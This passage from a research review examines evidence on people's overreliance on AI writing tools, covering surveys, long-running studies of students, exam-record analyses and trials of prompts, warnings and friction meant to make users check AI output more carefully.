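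None of the studies compared low stakes with high ones, so they can't show whether people learn less from AI when a text doesn't matter. They used essays, cover letters and school exercises, which let people practise skills many of them want. Nobody tested whether handing hundreds of routine emails to AI weakens any of a person's skills.

Low stakes also make the unaided scores harder to interpret, because a person who does badly might have done well with more effort. This matters most for the reading experiment, where participants could skip questions without penalty. The researchers could have paid a random half of the participants for correct answers after removing the AI. If the gap between AI users and everyone else had closed in that half, it would have shown that the AI reduced people's willingness to work at a problem but not their ability to solve it.

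## Surveys and long-running studies of dependence

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session. Surveys can cover people's actual work, and some studies have followed the same people for a year or more.

The survey by Lee and colleagues is the most informative about low-stakes tasks. Its 319 participants used AI at work at least once a week, and each described three times they had done so. After removing vague and duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples.

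### When people say they think critically

For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and why. The researchers had first shown them what might count, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email. This gave everyone a similar understanding of the question, but it may have prompted some to claim checks they would not otherwise have mentioned. Participants reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59%.

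They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no answers, to see which ratings went with a yes. The odds of a yes, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, halved with each extra point of confidence in AI (a change of −0.69 in the logarithm of the odds) and rose by a factor of 1.3 with each extra point of confidence in oneself (a change of +0.26).

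For example, if someone had a 60% chance of saying yes, one more point of confidence in AI would lower that chance to about 43%, while one more point of self-confidence would raise it to about 66%. The evidence for the link with self-confidence is much weaker, though the link was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People who were more confident about evaluating the output also reported more critical thinking. Whether they were using AI to create something, find information or get advice made no detectable difference.

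Participants also reported whether AI had changed the effort required for six mental activities. They said understanding and organising information took less effort in 79% of the examples where it was relevant, and evaluating quality took less in 55%. People with more confidence in AI reported larger reductions in five of the six activities. These reductions are hard to interpret because AI may have made the same amount of thinking easier, done some of the thinking itself or led people to think less. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused less effort on the task with less effort in thinking critically, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

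### Simple tasks and unimportant tasks

These statistical models did not include how much each task mattered, so the survey's evidence about low stakes comes from participants' written explanations, which the researchers sorted by theme. In these, 55 people described skipping critical thinking on trivial tasks, such as writing social media posts and summarizing meeting minutes. Thinking critically to avoid a bad outcome came up in 116 people's answers. One participant double-checked a pharmacist's professional record because a mistake might have led to her suspension.

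These numbers show how many people raised a point, not how often it affected their work. Participants explained why they had thought critically only for examples where they said they had, and there were more of these than examples where they said they hadn't. The larger number for bad outcomes therefore doesn't mean that high stakes influence people more than low ones.

Many participants also assumed that AI is competent at simple tasks, often because it had done them well before. The person who had ChatGPT make a passage sound professional gave this reason, and did not say that the passage was unimportant. A simple task can still be important. A two-line notice to a regulator is easy to write, but a mistake in it may have serious consequences. People who trust AI with simple tasks would not check the notice, while those who skip checks only when little is at stake would check it but not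 a funny poem for a colleague's birthday, even though the poem is harder to write. Routine work is usually both simple and unimportant, so the survey can't separate the two reasons.

Other explanations had little to do with low stakes. Forty-four people said they had no time, including a sales representative who could lose the job by missing a daily quota. Seventy-two described difficulty getting AI to improve its answers. One of them had a reason to explore the tool, because colleagues had given her negative feedback on a document ChatGPT helped her write, but she still didn't know how she could have made the text better.

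### Whether low confidence comes before reliance

Confidence in AI may lead people to skip checks, but people who check may also find mistakes and lose confidence. Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish which causes which. Following the same people over time can help show which comes first.

For *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) surveyed the same 387 students of Chinese language and literature at three universities in eastern China four times in 2025, in February, April, September and November. The students rated on five-point scales how much they relied on AI for literary writing tasks such as coming up with ideas, and how confident they were that they could write poems, prose and short stories themselves.

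The researchers compared two accounts of how reliance and confidence are connected. In the erosion account, confidence comes from succeeding at difficult things, so a student who lets AI think of the plot and the opening line becomes less confident because she has fewer successes of her own. In the compensation account, the student loses confidence first, perhaps after discouraging feedback on a story, and turns to AI to avoid a blank page. Restricting AI might help in the first case, but in the second it would take away something she uses to cope without addressing the cause.

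A finding that reliant students are less confident would not show that one causes the other, and surveying them repeatedly can also mislead. Suppose one student always scores 4 for reliance and 2 for confidence, while another always scores 2 for reliance and 4 for confidence. Higher reliance in February then predicts lower confidence in April, although neither student has changed. A standard cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether each measure predicts the other at the next survey, can make this stable difference look like an effect of one on the other.

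Du and Yu used a version that avoids the problem by splitting each score into parts:

score = average for that survey + the student's usual distance from the average + her deviation in that survey

The model then uses only the deviations:

reliance now = a × previous reliance + b × previous confidence + unexplained change

confidence now = c × previous confidence + d × previous reliance + unexplained change

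If b is negative, lower confidence is followed by more reliance, which supports compensation. If d is negative, more reliance is followed by lower confidence, which supports erosion. The two students in the example never deviate from their usual levels, so their data support neither account.

The results clearly supported compensation. When a student's confidence was one point below her usual level, her reliance at the next survey was about 0.24 points higher than it would otherwise have been. When her reliance was one point above its usual level, her confidence was later about 0.10 points lower, though this difference could be due to chance. In standard deviations, the two effects were −0.276 and −0.085.

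These results are not evidence against erosion. Du and Yu calculated that their study had only a 53% chance of detecting an erosion effect as small as the one they estimated, and would have needed about 700 students for an 80% chance. Among the 298 students who completed all four surveys, the erosion effect was statistically significant. Erosion may also take more than a year to appear, while a student could turn to AI after one bad experience.

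Average reliance stayed just under 3 and average confidence at about 3.2 in every survey over the year, so respondents did not become more dependent overall.

The model controls for stable differences between students, but it can't rule out the effects of events during the year. A run of harder assignments might lower a student's confidence first and increase her use of AI later, without the drop in confidence causing the increase. The study also measured confidence rather than ability, and a student can lose confidence while her writing improves.

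If the compensation account is right, one path to dependence starts with writing that people care about but doubt they can do. Some of the people in Lee and colleagues' survey resemble this group, since they doubted their ability to check grammar or write legal letters and accepted the AI's text by default. The office worker hardly fits, because he or she already knows how to announce a new meeting time.

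### Stress, trust and perceived learning

Pressure also stands out in *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (Liu, Zhuang and Wang, 2026). The researchers surveyed 229 journalism students at two Chinese universities just after they had written a literature review in class for a midterm grade. The students could use AI if they marked what it had written. To measure dependence, the researchers asked, for example, whether students would feel anxious if they couldn't use AI and whether they had tried to cut down and failed.

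Academic stress was the strongest predictor of dependence, with a coefficient of 0.306. Other factors in the model being equal, a student whose stress was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on dependence. Trust in AI was also associated with more dependence (0.212). AI literacy had a negative coefficient (−0.196), which suggests that students who understand AI better depend on it less.

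The evidence linking higher AI literacy to lower dependence is weaker than it looks. On its own, literacy had almost no correlation with dependence (−0.006), and the negative link appeared only after the model accounted for the other factors. The students also rated their own literacy, and some may have overestimated it.

The link with stress could run in either direction, since a student who can't write without AI may fall behind and become stressed. If stress does cause dependence, these students differ from the users described in the low-stakes claim, who rely on AI because a text hardly matters to them. Liu, Zhuang and Wang interviewed eight of the students and heard about tight deadlines and about classmates who got high marks for papers written with AI.

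In *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, Li, Zhang and Yang (2026) surveyed 982 students in China about their coursework in general, not writing in particular. Students who were more dependent on AI thought they were learning slightly less. The overall association was −0.087, so differences in dependence could account for less than 1% of the variation in perceived learning.

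Li, Zhang and Yang divided the link between students' dependence and how much they thought they learned into an indirect part, through persistence, and a direct part. More dependent students were less likely to keep going when work was difficult or dull (−0.257), and students who kept going thought they learned more (0.497). Multiplying these two figures gives an indirect link of −0.128. The direct link was 0.041, which was indistinguishable from zero. The total link is the sum of the two parts, −0.087.

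In a simpler version of the analysis, the overall link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how often students used AI. The estimate barely changed, from −0.065 to −0.053, so the adjustment mainly shows that the evidence was already weak. The researchers also had no record of which students shared a class, and classmates' answers may be similar, which would make the results less certain than they appear.

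The students were judging their own learning, and people who hand in polished AI work may overestimate how much they have learned. Dependence may therefore still be harmful.

### Different kinds of reliance

These studies measure different things. Du and Yu asked how much work students handed to AI, while the other two surveys included anxiety or withdrawal, so a student could score high on one scale and low on another. Hossain and Nawmi developed a 20-question scale that separates types of reliance in academic writing by how much control writers keep and how much of the work they hand over.

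| Type of reliance | What the student does |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Uses AI deliberately and evaluates what it produces |
| Instrumental | Hands over surface tasks, such as rephrasing, but does the main thinking |
| Dialogic | Develops ideas in conversation with AI but remains the author of the result |
| Dependent | Hands over most of the work, including ideas and arguments, and accepts the output uncritically |

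Hossain and Nawmi tested the scale on 382 undergraduates at a US university. Strategic reliance was the highest score for 131 students, instrumental for 118, dialogic for 116 and dependent for 17. That last group, 4% of the sample, could understate how many students depend on AI, because a student can score high on dependent reliance and slightly higher on another type. Some students may also have given answers that made them look more careful than they are. Hossain and Nawmi don't propose a cutoff score for dependence.

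If the office worker answered similar questions about her emails, she would probably score high on dependent reliance. The score would measure how much she hands over, but not whether it would have been worth writing the emails herself.

The scale's developers also warn against treating students' reported benefits as evidence of better writing. They asked whether students used AI to achieve results such as clarity or originality, so students who handed the most work to AI could report the greatest benefits.

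### Exam scores in a Chinese county

School records can show results that students can't estimate themselves. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combined 30 months of homework and exam records with a survey of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in one county in central China. In June 2025, teachers told students to check the registration dates in their AI apps, and the students then reported whether they used AI and when they had started.

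The researchers compared students who had started using AI with students who never had:

effect = change in AI users' scores − change in never-users' scores over the same period

If both groups start at 100, and the AI users fall to 85 while the never-users rise to 105, the estimated effect is −20, although the AI users' own scores fell by only 15. News coverage can blur this distinction. Zhang (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* that students' monthly scores had "dropped by 20 per cent", which sounds like a fall from their own earlier marks.

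Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than the comparison predicted, and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. After about two years, scores were 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university entrance exam.

The monthly exams covered nine subjects. Scores were about 27% lower in social sciences, which included politics and geography, 22% lower in science and mathematics, 17% lower in English, and 9% lower in Chinese. The researchers did not report a separate score for writing, so it is unclear how much of the loss, if any, was in writing ability.

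Copying seems to explain much of the loss. About 81% of AI users finished their homework much faster than the fastest non-users and got high marks for it, but did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. This fits Contractor and Reyes' experiment, in which students with AI learned more and spent no less time on the task.

The overall loss is 1.4 standard deviations of students' average exam scores, enough to take a typical student below about 92% of the comparison group. The loss looks bigger on this measure because averages across several subjects vary less than scores in one subject. Measured against the spread in a single subject, it is about half as large, but still bigger than the harm in most of the experiments that tested people after taking AI away.

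Some of the difference may have causes other than AI, because students chose whether and when to start using it. The method assumes that users' and never-users' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. It accounts for lasting differences, such as one group having always done better at school, but not for changes around the time a student starts using AI. For example, a student who is losing interest in school might start copying her homework from AI, but her exam scores would have fallen even without it. This is more plausible given Du and Yu's results, which suggest that students turn to AI after their confidence drops.

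The loss was small in the first month and grew over the next five, as it would if students were missing practice and falling further behind. But a gradual loss of interest could produce the same pattern. The entrance exam estimates are also limited because students who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by mid-2023, when very few in the county used it, and such early users may be unusual.

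Strömberg and colleagues also found that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. They suggest that students or teachers may be adapting. Even if AI caused the whole loss, most of it could come from new material that students never learned.

### What people can report about their own reliance

People are the best source on some things that usage records can't show, such as why they skipped a check or whether they feel able to write without AI.

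Survey respondents are less reliable about their own habits, especially the most automatic ones. Lee and colleagues asked participants to describe three uses of AI in detail, and people probably chose occasions they remembered well. An office worker might describe a report she spent an hour on and forget the 30 AI-drafted emails she only glanced at before sending that week. If so, the survey would miss much of the low-stakes use that it seems well placed to study.

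People may also have reasons to see their own use as harmless. The journalism students generally thought using AI only when they needed it did not count as dependence. Some mixed the output of several AI tools to avoid detection and saw this as a sign of skill. People may not discover that they have become dependent on AI until they have to write without it, so a questionnaire can't replace a test of writing without it.

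Comparing survey answers with behaviour would help. Liu, Zhuang and Wang's students had to mark the AI-written parts of their literature reviews. Researchers could use those marks to check whether students who felt dependent had used more AI text. Du and Yu also recommend combining surveys with records of AI use.

Neither of the two long-running studies recorded how much a task mattered to the student who used AI for it. Du and Yu asked about literary writing in general, so a student who used AI for ungraded exercises but wrote her graded stories alone could get the same score as one who did the opposite. Strömberg and colleagues had separate records for weekly homework and for exams that decide which school or university a student can attend. But the exams were closed-book, so the results can't show whether students would choose to rely on AI less when more is at stake.

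A future panel survey could ask people about the last few texts they wrote, including how important each one was, how much of it AI wrote and whether they checked it. Researchers could then compare how the same person handles important and unimportant writing. If they added a short writing test without AI each year, they could find out whether people who give AI only their unimportant writing get worse at important writing.

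## Trials of prompts, friction and teaching that aim to reduce overreliance

A remedy for overreliance can also test an explanation for it. Suppose the office worker sends a draft with the wrong date, and her company then sets up the tool so that she must explain why each draft is right before sending it. If she starts catching wrong dates, she probably could have caught them before but wasn't paying attention. If she still misses them, she may not know the right date or may not care enough to check.

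The experiments on pay showed that rewards can also make people more careful, but office workers aren't paid extra for checking an email. The trials below used questions, delays, information and teaching instead. Most measured whether people became more careful about what they accepted. Only one recorded which features of a tool people used, and only one tested their writing without AI.

### Making people think before they accept

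Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgement and push a person to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether these devices reduce overreliance on AI.

For each of a series of meal pictures, the 199 participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for about a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the advice, or make their own choice first.

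When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice right away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using one of the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right. The designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice, which suggests that inattention was only part of the problem.

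Accuracy across all the pictures was almost the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%), so the designs must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The three designs did about equally well, and the experiment can't show whether a pause works better than deciding first.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others. This was true when participants had to get both ingredients right. The difference was small for finding the ingredient to remove, where people who enjoy such thinking improved by 21 percentage points and the others by 17.

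### Asking students for reasons

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) applied the idea to writing. Students in a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis, and took about 12 minutes on average. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

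The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion with a click. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Clicks only | Clicks and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but the fall for flawed ones was too large for that, and it appeared for all four kinds of flaw.

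A third group could accept all suggestions at once, as many commercial tools allow, and 32% of them did. Among students who had to click on every suggestion, 31% accepted them all, so extra clicks alone don't seem to make people think.

The result is good evidence that inattention contributed to the problem, since many students could reject bad advice once they had to explain their decisions. It is unclear exactly why this worked, because asking for reasons may have hinted that something was wrong, and writing them took time. But a hint would help only students who were able to find the flaws. The activity was ungraded, so this is one of the few trials of a remedy on low-stakes writing.

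The students' reasons suggest that lack of knowledge was also a problem. Many who accepted flawed suggestions wrote only a few words, such as "worth adding", or relied on a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice". Others repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow.

Students who rejected the illogical conclusion usually explained what was wrong with it, which they could work out from the text. The invented theory was harder to recognise. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned that it might be false, while 24 said it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, and 18 of those 24 gave no other reason. Someone who reasons this way would also reject a real study that didn't suit their argument.

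Tao and colleagues did not assess whether the revised proposals were better. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

A different experiment suggests that not every question helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to state the assumptions behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and some did both.

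People who answered the question about assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group did clearly better or worse than people who got no question. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy. The questions may have had little room to help, because Ghosh and colleagues asked everyone to write feedback on each plan and offered a bonus for good feedback, so even people who got no question had a reason to look for errors.

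### Warnings and facts about the AI

Reading a warning takes much less effort than writing a reason. In a 2024 comparison reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a warning alongside two stronger measures. Their 400 participants answered two questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered on their own first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some received good advice and others bad advice.

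One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw the AI's less certain words highlighted in red, and a third got reasoning that stopped short of stating the answer. To see whether people had become more discerning or only more suspicious, the researchers calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. The table gives the results for the law school questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

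| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words in red | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the reminder improved the ratio by more than chance could easily explain. The other two reduced reliance on bad advice but may also have reduced reliance on good advice. None of the three improved the ratio for the jars or made people's final answers clearly more accurate on either task.

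The reminder's success is hard to reconcile with other results. Every student in the trial by Tao and colleagues saw a note that AI can make mistakes, and those who only had to click still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. The warning about exaggerated political opinions, described earlier, also had no reliable effect. Participants in the trial by Bo and colleagues first answered alone, which is itself a forcing device, so they had something to compare the advice with. The researchers expect people to start ignoring a reminder that appears every time.

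Information about the AI can also change how much of its text people use. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the US wrote two short texts with an AI that suggested the next few words. Before writing, one group saw a chart of how the AI had answered survey questions about topics such as family, trust and religion. The AI supplied 24% of this group's final text, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. The texts by people who saw the chart were also less similar to one another.

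The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The analysis treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Two other groups answered the survey questions themselves before seeing the AI's answers, and they did not clearly rely on the AI less than people who saw no chart. People who use less AI text also may not be rejecting the bad text in particular. The same problem applies to the overlap bars in Welzel and Vincent's editor.

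In a task resembling the office worker's emails, some participants had to ask their boss for two weeks' leave. Their messages were vague whether or not they had seen the chart. Most cited a "family emergency" or "personal matters", and only about 16% gave a specific reason. By contrast, people who had seen the chart often added personal stories when they wrote about a favourite food. Gao and colleagues suggest that it is harder to put personal detail into a practical request. Participants may also not have wanted to add any, since a vague reason often satisfies a boss and protects the employee's privacy.

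### Coaching over nine weeks

A prompt that works during one task may not improve a person's later writing. Yuan (2026), in *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, followed 92 Chinese undergraduates learning English. In weeks 2 to 5, they wrote four essays with an AI that interrupted them with prompts when, for example, they stopped adding words or made a weak claim. Each essay had up to two rounds of prompts.

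For one group, the AI commented on something in the student's draft, explained why a particular strategy would help and asked an open question. The other group got ready-made advice, such as a suggestion to review their main argument, and then had to say whether it was helpful. All the students wrote an essay without AI in weeks 1, 6 and 9, and filled in a questionnaire about their dependence on AI.

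| | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence (1 to 5), personalised prompts | 3.01 | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Dependence (1 to 5), ready-made prompts | 3.10 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Unaided writing (34 to 100), personalised prompts | 70.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Unaided writing (34 to 100), ready-made prompts | 69.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

Dependence fell more in the group given personalised prompts than in the group given other prompts, and the difference remained three weeks after the prompts stopped. Dependence still fell by 0.35 points in the second group. Because both groups received prompts, the study can't show whether prompts caused the fall they shared.

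The questionnaire covered AI use in general, including how useful students found it. A student could therefore score lower because she had become less impressed with AI, even if she was no better able to write without it.

Unaided writing improved in both groups, but Yuan found no clear evidence that one group improved more than the other. The personalised group was 3.2 points ahead in week 6, more than chance would easily explain, but it had started 0.9 points ahead, and by week 9 its lead was smaller and less certain.

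Students who received personalised prompts may have used AI more carefully in their AI-assisted essays. In the logs, they followed passive use of AI with more passive use 28.5% of the time, compared with 39.8% in the other group. But this was one of 20 comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for that number.

The course with bounded AI access, described earlier, gives somewhat stronger evidence that structured use can improve unaided writing. Teachers can also change the task. Welzel and Vincent describe an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text as tasks demanded more complex thinking.

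### A tool built for planning and questioning

Some designers try to make thoughtful use easier rather than careless use harder. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this with 49 students in a first-year writing course. The tool, VISAR, shows an essay as a map of connected claims and evidence. Students can ask the AI to develop an idea, suggest evidence, raise a counterargument or look for weak logic. They can also ask it to write a rough draft.

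Each class used VISAR for a week to revise essays the students had already drafted. In the logs, 71% of actions were changes to the map and only 6% were requests for a new draft. The researchers conclude that students choose features that make them think when a tool offers them. But most changes to the map were edits to its text. About one in five requests for AI help (95 of 460) were for a new draft, and a single draft can replace far more of a student's work than a suggested counterargument can.

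The VISAR logs are the only evidence from these trials about the range of uses people try. In 40 of the 66 writing sessions, students used the tool lightly, mostly to develop ideas, while in 22 they combined several features. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, so it is unclear whether VISAR led students to try more. It plausibly could help students who have difficulty envisioning what a chatbot can do, because a student who sees a button for counterarguments doesn't have to think of asking for one. The instructors had also demonstrated the features in a 75-minute class, which may have affected students' use of the tool as much as its design did.

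Across 37 essays, students who asked for more evidence, counterarguments and checks of their logic tended to write better essays, while those who asked for more drafts tended to write worse ones. These are correlations, and weaker writers may have wanted more drafts. In one class, 14 students took the same eight-question quiz on argument before and after using VISAR, and their average score rose from 5.8 to 7.5. VISAR may not have caused the rise, because the students had already seen the questions and were taking a writing course. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the students' unaided writing improved.

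### What friction costs

A common objection is that slowing people down on a trivial task wastes more than it saves. The trial by Tao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. Among students who did not simply accept everything, the typical student took about five minutes to decide on the eight suggestions when required to give reasons and two minutes otherwise. Students who had to give reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion out of four.

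That seems worth the time for a proposal when half the advice is bad. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed, and students caught the same proportion of flaws, avoiding each one would take about half an hour. The objection is convincing for emails like the office worker's. Three minutes for eight suggestions is about 22 seconds each, and if she had to spend that long justifying each of 1,000 emails, she would lose about six hours, mostly on drafts that had nothing wrong with them.

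Friction might still be worthwhile as training. Tao and colleagues suggest that repeated justification could make careful evaluation a habit, which would then help with more important texts, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is Yuan's finding that the gap in dependence scores lasted for three weeks after the prompts ended, though Yuan found no clear difference in unaided writing.

Users can also treat friction as a formality. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, usually with short, superficial comments. Some students correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but gave "Not really necessary" as their reason, so they may not have thought about the choice.

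Evidence on how these measures affect user satisfaction is mixed. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex, but were not clearly less willing to use them often. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that designs for satisfaction might encourage overreliance. All three measures that Bo and colleagues tested made the advice seem less helpful, and leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice about the jars.

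Other users minded less. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear increase in workload from their questions. They also interviewed 12 people who had worked with and without the questions, and only two preferred not to have them in everyday tools. One complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". Most of the 34 students who answered a voluntary survey about VISAR found its main features helpful. But all these people were taking part in a study or a class and had set aside time for the task, unlike someone hurrying through email.

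None of the trials shows whether people would keep using a slower tool if they could switch to a faster one, as an office worker could by opening another chatbot in a new tab. In Yuan's study, 92 of the 100 students who enrolled finished, but they had volunteered and had no faster version to choose.

A company could avoid much of the downside by asking writers for reasons only when a text is important. But the tool would often have to rely on writers to say which texts are important, so the extra questions would mainly come up on texts they already took seriously. They could still accept everything else after only a glance.
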